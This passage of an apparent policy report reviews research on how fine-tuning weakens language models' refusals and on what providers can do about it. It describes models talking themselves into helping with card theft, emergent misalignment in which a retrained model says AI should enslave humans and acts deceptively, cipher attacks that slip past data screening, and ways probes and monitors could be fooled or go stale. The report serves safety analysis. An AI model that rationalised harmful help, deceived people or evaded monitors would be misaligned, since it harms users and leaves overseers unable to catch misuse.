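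In 84 of the 138 retrained models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Every LoRA run that trained one of the seven main models on Alpaca produced a rise this large. The median rise was 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for the programming tasks. Training on the mathematics and medical questions mostly changed refusal rates by only a few points, with one model as an exception. Some runs made a model safer. Gemma-3-12B complied with 7.3% of harmful requests before training and 1.7% after the most favourable run.

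Training on general instructions probably weakens safety training more than training on mathematics problems does, because general instructions resemble what people type into a chatbot, including harmful requests. Mathematics problems have a distinctive form, so a model that learns to answer them immediately may be less likely to do the same with other requests.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on narrower tasks a business might want, including database queries and conversation summaries. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts to which each open-weight model gave a harmful answer.

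| Model | Before training | After database queries | After mathematics problems | After conversation summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 30.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 33.9 |

Fine-tuning on narrow business data can evidently make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a closed model, through OpenAI's service. The original model gave no harmful answers in their test, but after training on the database queries, it gave harmful answers to 12.4% of the prompts. Its score on the queries rose only from 97.5 to 100, so a real customer would have made the model much less safe for a very small improvement.

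Results for the same model and data can differ a lot between research groups. After Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM8K mathematics problems, it complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. The figure in the table above is 7.6%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from LoRA training of the same model on the same problems. The groups used different training settings and tests, and either could explain the disagreement.

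How much safety training survives depends partly on the fine-tuning settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the reported damage comes from poor choices of learning rate and batch size (how many examples go into each update). When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, on Dolly, it gave harmful answers to 16% of their test prompts. Tuning the settings reduced this to 4.6% and left the model about as useful as before. They attribute this to a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which the model still refuses harmful requests. Smaller, steadier updates teach the model the same task without moving its weights out of this region, as large, erratic updates can.

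They did better still by keeping a running average of the weights during training and using the average as the finished model:

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

The average starts at the original weights and moves away from them slowly when η is close to 1. This brought harmful answers down to about 3% without any safety examples.

These results are encouraging for a provider that runs the training itself, because it can limit the learning rate. But the 16% and 4.6% come from a program that counted any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as safe, and such an answer can still be harmful. The models were also small, with at most seven billion weights. Good settings probably explain some of the difference between studies, but Cao and colleagues found large losses in safety with fairly ordinary settings.

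The choice of data mattered as much as the settings. In the same study, a model trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, gave no harmful answers, and training on 50,000 examples raised the rate to only 0.19%. Alpaca, a similar kind of dataset, had raised it to 18%. Kim and colleagues compared each dataset with a set of safety examples and found ORCA slightly more similar, but judged the difference too small to explain the result. Nobody seems able to predict reliably, just by looking at a harmless dataset, how much it will weaken refusals.

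These percentages measure how often a model answers a harmful request, not how much its answers would help a criminal. Cao and colleagues cut every answer off after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so they measured only whether a model started to comply. Many of the test requests are also crude. A model that lists obvious steps for robbing a bank fails the test, but it does less harm than one that finds a flaw in a bank's software.

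### Reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the customers with the most ambitious plans, such as Harvey and Cursor, rely heavily on reinforcement learning. There is some reason to expect it to be gentler. The model learns from its own answers, so training doesn't push it towards somebody else's way of writing, and many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training then maximises

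average reward − β × D(new model, original model)

where D measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original's and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Cho and colleagues worked out what this implies when the reward is a simple check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. The best possible model under this formula gives each line of reasoning r a probability proportional to

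original probability of r × exp(g(r) / β)

where g(r) is the chance that r leads to a correct answer. If safe and unsafe lines of reasoning are equally likely to succeed, training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor on average, and the share of safe answers stays where it was. If one kind succeeds more often, safety changes by an amount that depends on how strongly success and safety are correlated.

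The assumption of no correlation is reasonable for training on mathematics, where a correct answer is neither safe nor unsafe, but much less so when a customer's scoring gives full marks for completing a request and none for declining it. Every refusal would then lower the score, so the model would learn to refuse less.

The proof also describes an ideal result that real training may not reach. It treats each prompt separately, but a real model answers every prompt with the same weights. If a run contains only mathematics problems, the penalty measures drift only on those problems, so it does not directly limit changes in the model's answers to harmful requests.

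Cho and colleagues tested several Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by about three percentage points. For two models that other groups had made by supervised fine-tuning, that share rose by 25 points. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning avoids the usual trade-off between safety and ability. Most of them work at AWS, which sells reinforcement learning to customers.

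That conclusion looks too strong. The average includes base models, which had little safety training to undo, and the biggest improvement came from one of them. On the largest set of prompts, a mathematics base model gave harmful answers 63% of the time before reinforcement learning and 38% afterwards. The finished models, which matter more to a provider concerned about refusals, gave harmful answers more often on the same prompts after training. The 7-billion-weight model's rate rose from 14.3% to 17.1% after mathematics training and to 14.9% after code training, and the 32-billion-weight model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after mathematics training.

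Even so, reinforcement learning did far less damage than supervised training. The two supervised models started from the same 32-billion-parameter model and reached 28% and 50%. They learned from different data, so the comparison is not fair, but the data alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Yong and Bach (2025) got much worse results in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, that developers had trained on mathematics, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful prompts, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. The problem appeared both in models trained only by supervised fine-tuning and in models trained only by reinforcement learning.

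The models' written reasoning shows part of what went wrong. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model noted that the request was a problem. It then wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the prompt hadn't mentioned this, and helped. Reasoning of this kind preceded 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the prompts were safe, the models classified 95–99% of them correctly, which fits the finding that retrained models still recognise harmful requests.

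The two studies are hard to reconcile. Yong and Bach set the threshold for harm at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, a strict standard that would raise their figures. They also tested models that other groups had trained, so they could not control the penalty for drift or the length of training. A cautious reading is that reinforcement learning can leave refusals mostly intact but does not do so reliably. A provider that offers reinforcement learning with customers' own scoring would have to check each resulting model.

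### LoRA compared with full-parameter training

Most research does not show whether LoRA or full-parameter fine-tuning weakens safety more, which a provider would want to know when choosing which to offer. Thinking Machines Lab and *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* both compared how well the two methods teach a task, and the latter also measured how much general ability the model keeps, but neither tested refusals. A method that preserves more of a model's mathematical ability could still weaken its refusals just as much.

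SafeTuneBed, a testing toolkit from Hossain and colleagues, also leaves the question open because all its published runs use LoRA on a single model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. After LoRA training on harmless data, the model failed to refuse 12% to 25% of harmful prompts, depending on the task. Hossain and colleagues also reviewed 24 recent methods for protecting refusals and found that researchers had tested more than 60% of them on a combination of datasets that nobody else had used, so a provider can learn very little by comparing results across papers.

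Two of the 2026 studies trained the same models on the same harmless data by both methods. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model answered. The ranges cover nine runs, using three datasets and three random seeds (numbers that determine the random parts of a run).

| Study and model | Training data | Before | After LoRA | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Three instruction datasets | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 53.5–84.4 |
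| Cao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Three instruction datasets | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 40.6–70.8 |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2 | 2.4 | 75.4 |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2 | 44.8 | 71.2 |
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3 | 4.5 | 63.6 |
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 7.3 | 9.1 | 57.9 |

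Full-parameter training damaged refusals more than LoRA did in every row of the table. LoRA's advantage was very large with 100 examples and smaller with 5,000, especially for Llama. Guo and colleagues conclude that LoRA protects refusals at first by limiting how much the model changes, but that the damage builds up as the data grows. Customers who want full-parameter access have far more than 5,000 examples. Thomson Reuters trained on 200 billion tokens, and nobody has published a comparison of refusals near that scale.

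The full-training figures from Guo and colleagues probably exaggerate the difference. After full training on 5,000 examples, Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on its four-choice questions. No customer would deploy a model that scored so near chance. These runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, at which Kim and colleagues had seen Llama-2's training go wrong early and the model stay unsafe.

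Cao and colleagues used a lower learning rate of 0.00002 for full training and one ten times higher for LoRA, close to the ratio that Thinking Machines Lab found best. Their comparison is the more realistic of the two, and it shows a smaller but still substantial gap between the methods. It has its own bias in LoRA's favour, because they applied LoRA only to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A customer who applied it to all the layers, as Thinking Machines Lab did, would change more of the model and might remove more refusals.

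Full training may weaken refusals more simply because the model learns more from each example. If so, a customer who trained a LoRA add-on for longer to reach the same quality might weaken refusals just as much. To test this, researchers would have to train with both methods until the models did equally well on the customer's task and then compare refusals, which neither study did.

Full-parameter training probably weakens refusals more than LoRA does, and how much more depends on the settings and the amount of data. The evidence comes from three models with no more than about eight billion weights. It supports testing fully retrained models more carefully, but gives little support for selling LoRA as the safe option. In the realistic comparison, Llama went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to answering between a third and three-fifths of them after a LoRA add-on was trained on 1,600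 harmless examples.

### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals matter only when someone makes a harmful request. Narrow training can also make a model respond badly to innocent questions, as Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI, but the retrained model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice, and acted deceptively in tasks unrelated to code.

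The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, appeared in Nature in January 2026. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia (2026), the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained version did so more than 80% of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original never did. The researchers selected those questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would give misaligned answers in ordinary use.

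The control experiments narrowed down the cause. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper that builds on this work, models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code alone does not cause it. The effect also disappeared when the insecure code came with a harmless reason, such as a lesson on security. A referee's summary in Nature's peer review file for the article mentions a similar control, in which the user asks for insecure code and the assistant supplies it, and that training had no broad effect either.

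These controls are informative because they kept the insecure code but changed what the examples implied about the assistant. An assistant that secretly gives a user dangerous code is behaving maliciously, while one that writes the same code for a security class is being helpful. The researchers suggest that rewarding bad behaviour in one task strengthens that type of behaviour in general, though according to Nature Asia's English summary, it is still unclear how it spreads from task to task.

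*Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats emergent misalignment as an erosion of the original safety training. According to Guo and colleagues, the paper argues that narrow training breaks safety when it interferes with internal features that the task and the safety behaviour share. This would link emergent misalignment to the loss of refusals after harmless training, but it doesn't easily explain the control experiments. Training on insecure code for a security class should interfere with many of the same features, yet it didn't change the model's wider behaviour.

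The control experiments are mostly reassuring for honest customers. A security company that trains a model on flawed code can state its reason for doing so in the examples, with almost no extra work. A moderation model such as Reddit's is trained on abusive posts, but its task is to label them, so the examples don't train it to be abusive.

Customers are most at risk when they don't know their data is bad. A software company's archive may contain thousands of security flaws that its programmers never noticed, and a financial adviser's old emails may include advice that served the firm better than the client. Neither company would think to add an explanation. A few such examples in a large, mostly sound dataset would probably do much less harm than a dataset made up of them, but the published rates for GPT-4o don't show how many it takes to cause harm.

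The effect also varies by model and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another. A provider could easily miss the effect, because a test made up of harmful requests would detect weakened refusals but not dangerous advice given in response to ordinary questions.

### What carries over to the largest closed models

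Only two of these experiments retrained a leading provider's closed model. One used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the other its GPT-4o, both now well behind the best models. Both experiments probably trained a LoRA-like add-on, since that is how OpenAI and Microsoft have offered most fine-tuning. No one seems to have published measurements of how full-parameter training affects a large closed model's refusals.

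The two results do show that this problem isn't limited to small or carelessly trained models. OpenAI had put far more work into making GPT-4.1 safe than most developers of open-weight models can, and fine-tuning on a harmless dataset still made it less safe.

Larger models may keep somewhat more of their safety training. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, LoRA training on instruction data left the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answering 23–34% of harmful requests, while the 32-billion-parameter version answered 13–22%. If that trend continued, a model many times larger might lose very little of its safety training. But the trend comes from one family of models, and emergent misalignment suggests the opposite, since GPT-4o was one of the models it affected most.

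More safety training may also help, but less than providers might hope. When Guo and colleagues gave Llama 10,000 extra safety examples instead of 256, most of the damage remained. However, their extra training was supervised, and large providers also use reinforcement learning on a much bigger scale. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour of the largest models an open question.

The best closed models also reason before they answer, and there is little evidence about models that do. Cao and colleagues exclude them from their claims about behaviour. The argument about opening words may apply less to these models, because they have already written a good deal about the request before the answer begins. But the models that Yong and Bach tested often produced excuses for helping in their reasoning. Those models had at most 32 billion weights, and their developers had mostly trained them for mathematics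 and code, with little attention to safety.

Outside researchers will find it hard to fill these gaps. Once OpenAI retires GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January, nobody will be able to repeat the two closed-model experiments on its service. AWS could publish refusal rates for Nova models before and after full-parameter fine-tuning, but Nova is too far behind the strongest models for those results to settle the question for the strongest ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run the experiment on their own models in a few days, and may have done so privately.

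Until providers publish results, they should expect training on harmless customer data to weaken a model's refusals to some degree, and full-parameter training to weaken them more than LoRA does. They can't predict the amount from the dataset, or even from an earlier run on the same dataset. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run and changed only the random seed, the share of harmful requests the model answered typically varied by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. A model that a customer retrains every month could therefore pass a safety test one month and fail it the next, even if the customer changed nothing.

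## Can the provider still screen, test and monitor?

Nobody can predict how much a customer's training will weaken a model's refusals, so a provider that allows such training has to check each job. Suppose a company that makes software for law firms wants to retrain every weight of a closed model on five billion tokens of contracts, court filings and client letters. If the training happens on the provider's servers, the provider can vet the company, screen the documents, influence the training run, test the result and watch how lawyers use it, though some of these checks work less well than they would for a small LoRA job. If the provider hands over the weights, it can still vet the company, but the other checks depend on the contract.

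### Vetting the customer

The provider will want to know who owns the company, what it plans to build, and who will be able to use the model. This vetting is easier in one way for full-parameter training, which attracts few customers who each pay a lot, so the provider can spend days on each one. Anthropic already screens who can use its strongest models. According to its *Covered Models*, only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5.2, while Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available. No provider seems to have published figures on how often it approves a customer who later misuses a model.

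Even good vetting of a company doesn't cover other people who may end up using its account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse it saw in 2026 involved business customers' stolen credentials. A thief who took the legal software company's access key would get a model that the provider had approved for somebody else. The provider might notice the thief if the model runs on its own servers, but it has almost no chance of doing so after a weight transfer.

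### Screening the training data

Providers usually run a classifier over the customer's training examples and reject the file if it flags too many. This catches openly harmful material, but not harmless data that weakens the model's refusals as a side effect. An honest customer's database queries can have this effect, and they contain nothing harmful for the classifier to flag.

Screening also works poorly against customers who hide what they are doing, as researchers showed in 2025 when they got past providers' moderated services. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested several defences against attacks designed to evade screening. OpenAI's moderation classifier recognised at most 0.2% of the harmful test items in any of the attacks. Data screening is therefore useful mainly against careless or unsophisticated customers.

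Screening also stops some honest customers. In autumn 2025, customers reported on OpenAI's developer forum that OpenAI had blocked a training file as unsafe and that a reinforcement learning job on mathematics problems had failed on safety grounds. These are the customers' own accounts, but mathematics problems are unlikely to be dangerous.

False alarms are a bigger problem than a classifier's accuracy suggests, because harmful jobs are rare. Suppose 1,000 customers submit jobs and two of the jobs are harmful. The classifier detects 95% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones:

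harmful jobs flagged = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

honest jobs flagged = 998 × 0.02 ≈ 20

The provider flags about 20 harmless jobs for every two harmful ones. It can pay people to investigate every flagged job, or it can reject them all automatically and turn away 20 honest customers. There is also about a 10% chance that at least one of the harmful jobs gets through.

A second check with the same error rates would reduce the 20 false alarms to less than one if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. The two checks would probably make some of the same mistakes, though, because the legal company's files will include criminal cases full of threats, fraud and drug dealing, and any classifier that reads text is likely to flag the same pages.

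With full-parameter training the provider has fewer jobs to review, but each one is much larger. If it accepts 40 customers a year, a check that wrongly flags 2% of customers produces about one false alarm, and staff could look at every job anyway. But a dataset of five billion tokens contains about five million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of them would produce 100,000 false alarms from a single honest customer. Staff could read only a sample, which would show what kind of data the customer has but could easily miss a small harmful part of it.

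### Protecting refusals during training

The provider can help the model keep refusing harmful requests by mixing safety examples into the customer's data, as Amazon does for Nova. Alternatively, it can limit how much training changes the model by using a lower learning rate, a penalty for drifting from the original model, or a constraint on the opening tokens of each answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from 2023, using database queries as the customer's task. The model had given no harmful answers before fine-tuning.

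| Method | Harmful prompts answered (%) | Score on database queries | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.4 | 99.4 | – |
| Mixing in safety data during training | 12.0 | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Constraining the opening tokens | 3.3 | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| Adjusting training token by token with a safety signal | 0.0 | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Resetting some of the weights afterwards | 2.1 | 96.8 | 1.33 |
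| Training on one refusal afterwards | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.02 |

Mixing in safety data helped surprisingly little here, and it lowered performance on the customer's task by five points. Constraining the opening tokens worked much better, which fits the evidence that refusals depend on how an answer begins. However, the comparison covers only one old model and comes from the inventors of the method in the last row. Li and colleagues found that how well a defence works depends on the model's architecture and on whether the model has already had safety training, so the ranking could differ for Nova or Gemini.

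Limiting drift also conflicts with the reason for full-parameter training. The provider can set a tight limit when a customer only wants answers in a particular format, because the model doesn't need to change much. But a customer training on billions of tokens is paying for a large change, and the same limit would prevent the model from learning much of the data.

Teaching an early checkpoint to refuse probably takes many more safety examples than preserving refusals in a model that already has them. Safety examples make up under 1% of all examples in Amazon's sample recipes for Nova, which may be too few to teach refusals.

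### Repair with a single example

The most striking result is in the last row of the table. Zhang and colleagues let the customer's training damage the model, then trained it for ten passes on a single example that an algorithm had chosen from 256 candidates. In the example, a user asks how to get around security checks and the assistant briefly refuses.

They measured safety in two ways. A classifier judged whether the model gave harmful answers to 330 harmful prompts, and GPT-4 rated its answers to another set of prompts on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. They also retested the model on the customer's task and on general ability.

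After training on ordinary business tasks, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to as many as 31% of the prompts. The repair cut this to zero in every case. The rate fell to 9–10% for Qwen2.5-7B and 16–19% for Mistral-7B, both slightly lower than before the customer's training. Scores on the customer's tasks dropped by at most 0.3 points. For GPT-4.1, the repair used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts, and the rate fell from 12.4% to zero. The repair took about a minute of GPU time, or roughly ten cents at $5 per GPU-hour. It even worked on a Llama model that had answered 95.5% of the prompts after training on openly harmful material.

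Zhang and colleagues explain this by looking at how training on a refusal changes the weights. Each training example pushes the weights in some combination of directions, and a refusal pushes mostly in very few. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 strongest directions accounted for 92% of the push. Different refusals also push in nearly the same directions, so one example has most of the effect of a hundred. Adding more examples improved safety very little and made the models worse at the customer's task.

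At that price, a provider that hosts training has little reason not to try the repair on every job. But the study's main measures do not include how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests. Li and colleagues count both too many and too few refusals as drift from the original safety training, and a legal model that refused to discuss fraud would be nearly useless. All the safety tests used harmful requests, so they can't show whether the repair also fixes emergent misalignment.

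The choice of example matters too. One version of Llama-2 answered 95.2% of harmful prompts. General refusals brought the rate down to between 0 and 0.3%, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. The general example that worked best is about getting around security checks, which a security company may have good reason to ask about. For such a customer, the provider would have to find an example that restores the other refusals but not that one.

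It is also unclear whether one example would be enough after much heavier training. The repair took no more passes on a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights than on one with seven billion, so model size alone doesn't seem to be an obstacle. But the customer datasets were tiny compared with five billion tokens. The repair lasts only until someone trains the model again, so the provider should make it the final step, though a partner that holds the weights can skip or undo it.

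### Retesting the finished model

The provider should then test exactly the weights the lawyers will use. OpenAI's service appears to have done this automatically. In March 2026, a customer on the OpenAI forum described a job that kept failing with an internal error during an evaluation called "refusals_v3", presumably a check that the tuned model still refused harmful requests. Another customer complained in October 2025 that a model had failed its safety tests although the same dataset had passed before. OpenAI may have made the tests stricter, or the failure may have been chance, since refusal rates vary between runs.

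How much a pass means depends on the number of prompts. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance that it gives none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

so a model that answers none of 330 harmful prompts could still have a true rate of about 0.9%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 prompts. A computer can run that many, but the result is only meaningful if the prompts resemble what a real attacker would ask.

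Refusal tests also miss anything new the model has learned. A LoRA add-on trained on a few thousand contracts is unlikely to teach the model a dangerous skill, but full-parameter training on billions of tokens of chemistry or security research might. The provider would then need to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities, which take experts much longer than an automated check of refusals. It could reasonably choose which tests to run based on the training data, with automated tests for the legal company's model and the full set for a drug laboratory's.

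If the provider transfers the weights, it could require the partner to submit each model for testing before release. The partner could still change the model afterward, and the provider would find out only if the partner told it or an inspection revealed the change.

### Detectors outside the model and inside it

Once the lawyers start using the model, the provider relies on detectors that examine each request and answer. Retraining can change the refusal behavior stored in the model's weights, but it doesn't change these detectors, because they are separate classifiers.

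Anthropic already relies heavily on safeguards around its strongest model. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, and Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. If those safeguards are mostly outside the model, a customer who retrained Fable would in effect be retraining Mythos, which Anthropic otherwise reserves for approved partners. The classifiers would still run, but they would be nearly the only safeguard left.

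A classifier can survive retraining and still become less accurate. Its developers will have tested it on the standard model's answers, and a retrained model may write in a company's private code or an unusual chemical notation that the classifier understands poorly. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, a project that Anthropic partly funded, tested an alternative that reads the model's internal activity. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B separately on a range of honest and harmful datasets. Their detector, a linear probe, takes a list of numbers h that represents the model's state at the last token and computes

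score = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned from labelled examples and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A provider can block requests that score above one threshold and review those in a band below it.

The table shows the lowest and highest results across the test sets. The honest models received both ordinary and harmful prompts.

| Detector | Harmful items recognised in attacks (%) | Prompts to honest models judged correctly (%) |
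|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0–0.2 | 65.9–99.8 |
| A Claude Sonnet model, told what to look for | 45.8–100 | 83.0–99.7 |
| The fine-tuned model, asked to judge the prompt | 87.4–99.9 | 86.0–99.9 |
| Probe | 96.8–100 | 99.6–100 |

The probe did well even on kinds of attack absent from its training data. Asking the fine-tuned model to judge prompts also gave good results, but a provider shouldn't rely on this method, because a dishonest customer can train the model to give the wrong verdict. Such a customer might also be able to train the model to fool a probe, and the researchers did not test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

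The probe's false alarm rate is reportedly "low to moderate". The provider can lower it by raising the threshold, but the probe will then miss more harmful requests. Even a rate as low as 0.4% would produce 4,000 false alarms a day if the legal company's users sent a million harmless requests daily.

Full-parameter training can also make a probe out of date, because the probe's w and b stay fixed while the customer changes the weights that produce h. If training moves the model's state for a given request from h to h + Δ, the sum inside the score changes by w · Δ. This shift may be negligible after a short training run, but training every weight on five billion tokens could make it large enough that the threshold is wrong, or change the model so much that w no longer has much to do with harm.

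The evidence so far is reassuring about short fine-tuning runs. The researchers trained their probe on activity from several fine-tuned models, and it worked on models outside its training data. Cao and colleagues' probes also kept working after the models were retrained, though most of that retraining used LoRA. Nobody seems to have tested a probe on a model fine-tuned on billions of tokens.

If a probe fails, refitting it should be feasible. When the researchers removed the direction their probe used and fitted another, the new probe was almost as accurate, and this remained true for about 100 directions. Because the signal is spread across so many directions, heavy training would probably leave some of it readable. A probe is tiny compared with the model, so fitting a new one takes little compute once the provider has a set of labelled requests. The provider could run that set through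 every retrained model and refit the probe whenever its accuracy drops. After a weight transfer, only the partner could do this, because a probe needs access to the running model.

### Anthropic's retention rule for Claude Fable 5

A detector that checks one request at a time will miss misuse that is visible only across many requests. Huxiu's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), a Chinese overview of restrictions between AI companies, reports Anthropic's allegation to US senators that operators linked to Alibaba used nearly 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, 2026, to copy its abilities. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would look like ordinary use. Comparing the accounts would reveal the pattern, but only if the provider had kept records of them.

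Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept no records. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, and would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on every cloud that offered the model. By default, none of its staff could read them. A small group of approved reviewers could open conversations through a controlled process, for instance when an automated system had flagged them, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

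Microsoft objected to the rule almost immediately. On June 10, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the rule (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*). The lawyers were mainly concerned about customer data, internal code and confidential information, according to Huxiu. Microsoft was offering the model to customers on its own cloud at the time, according to Anthropic's list of platforms.

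Microsoft may have had other motives. The Verge had reported in May that Microsoft was cancelling most of its internal licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and steering developers to its own product. But companies with no competing product had the same objection. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because of the rule.

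Anthropic yielded after twelve weeks and, on September 1, announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The system keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and send any warnings to the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible businesses could use Fable without retention for internal applications. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

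The system reached public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that each warning contains no prompts or answers and that no one at Anthropic or the cloud companies can review the conversations. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's cloud get the monitoring from Amazon or Google instead of Anthropic.

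Retention was therefore not the only way to look for patterns across requests, but Anthropic's own staff can no longer investigate them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank will probably do this well, since it already watches its employees for misconduct and wants to know if someone has stolen its credentials. But if the customer itself is misusing the model, the warning goes to the wrong people. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic, but they are weakest against the slow, scattered misuse that led to the retention rule.

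OpenAI's version seems better suited to dealing with dishonest customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across related interactions without exposing the text. It sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal, so the company learns that something may be wrong even if the customer wants to hide it.

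Both systems analyse records of conversations, so they should work on a retrained model much as they do on a standard one. If a customer has full-parameter access, the provider has good reason to insist on receiving the warnings itself, because monitoring may have to make up for refusals that training has weakened.

### The builder between the provider and its users

Monitoring is harder when the customer is an application builder, because the provider doesn't deal directly with the people using the model. The legal software company might send requests from thousands of lawyers at hundreds of firms through a single account. If one lawyer spends a week getting help with a fraud, the provider may see a few odd requests among millions and have no way to tell that they came from the same person. The company could connect them, but it may have promised the law firms that it won't read their work.

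The provider could ask the builder to attach a random code to each user's requests. It could then group requests by user without learning anyone's name, and ask the builder to block any user whose requests looked suspicious. This works only if the builder assigns the codes honestly and blocks users when asked. Cognition, a coding company that trains its own models, welcomed Anthropic's new system because its customers' data and identities "never leave our side". Anthropic would presumably need Cognition's help to identify a user whose requests triggered a warning.

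Builders also want to offer their own customers the same confidentiality. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC that the new system should help keep the data of Salesforce's customers private, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic already lets the makers of certain products built on Claude offer Fable without retention to their business customers, on agreed terms. Under each such arrangement, a warning has to pass through another company before it reaches someone who can judge it. A law firm, for example, may be no more willing to show a client's documents to its software supplier than to Anthropic, so only the firm's own staff may be allowed to read the conversation that caused the warning.

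Training data raises the same difficulty earlier in the process. Someone has to open the files for each of the 20 honest jobs that a classifier flags in every 1,000, and the legal company's files belong to its customers' clients. If the company's own staff check them, a dishonest company can clear itself. But some law firms will refuse to let their documents be used if the provider's staff check them. With only a few dozen full-parameter customers, a provider could pay for an outside reviewer whom both sides accept and who is bound by professional secrecy. The reviewer could read the flagged documents and tell the provider only whether the job should go ahead.

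## Who is responsible for a modified model?

A fault could still get past every one of these checks. For example, after the legal software company trains its model on thousands of criminal cases, the model might give a user a false statement that an innocent person was convicted of fraud. Hacker and Holweg imagine a similar case in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, in which news reports in the fine-tuning data cause a model to generate text accusing a law professor of a crime.

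If a modified model harms someone, that person will want compensation from either the provider that built it or the company that changed it. A regulator may also ask which of them should have tested and documented the new version. European law treats these as separate questions, so a company that has no obligations to the regulator can still have to compensate the victim.

### The EU's one-third rule

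The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model. It does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025), which enforces this part of the Act, tried to settle this in guidelines published that July. Under these guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if it causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, and the Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

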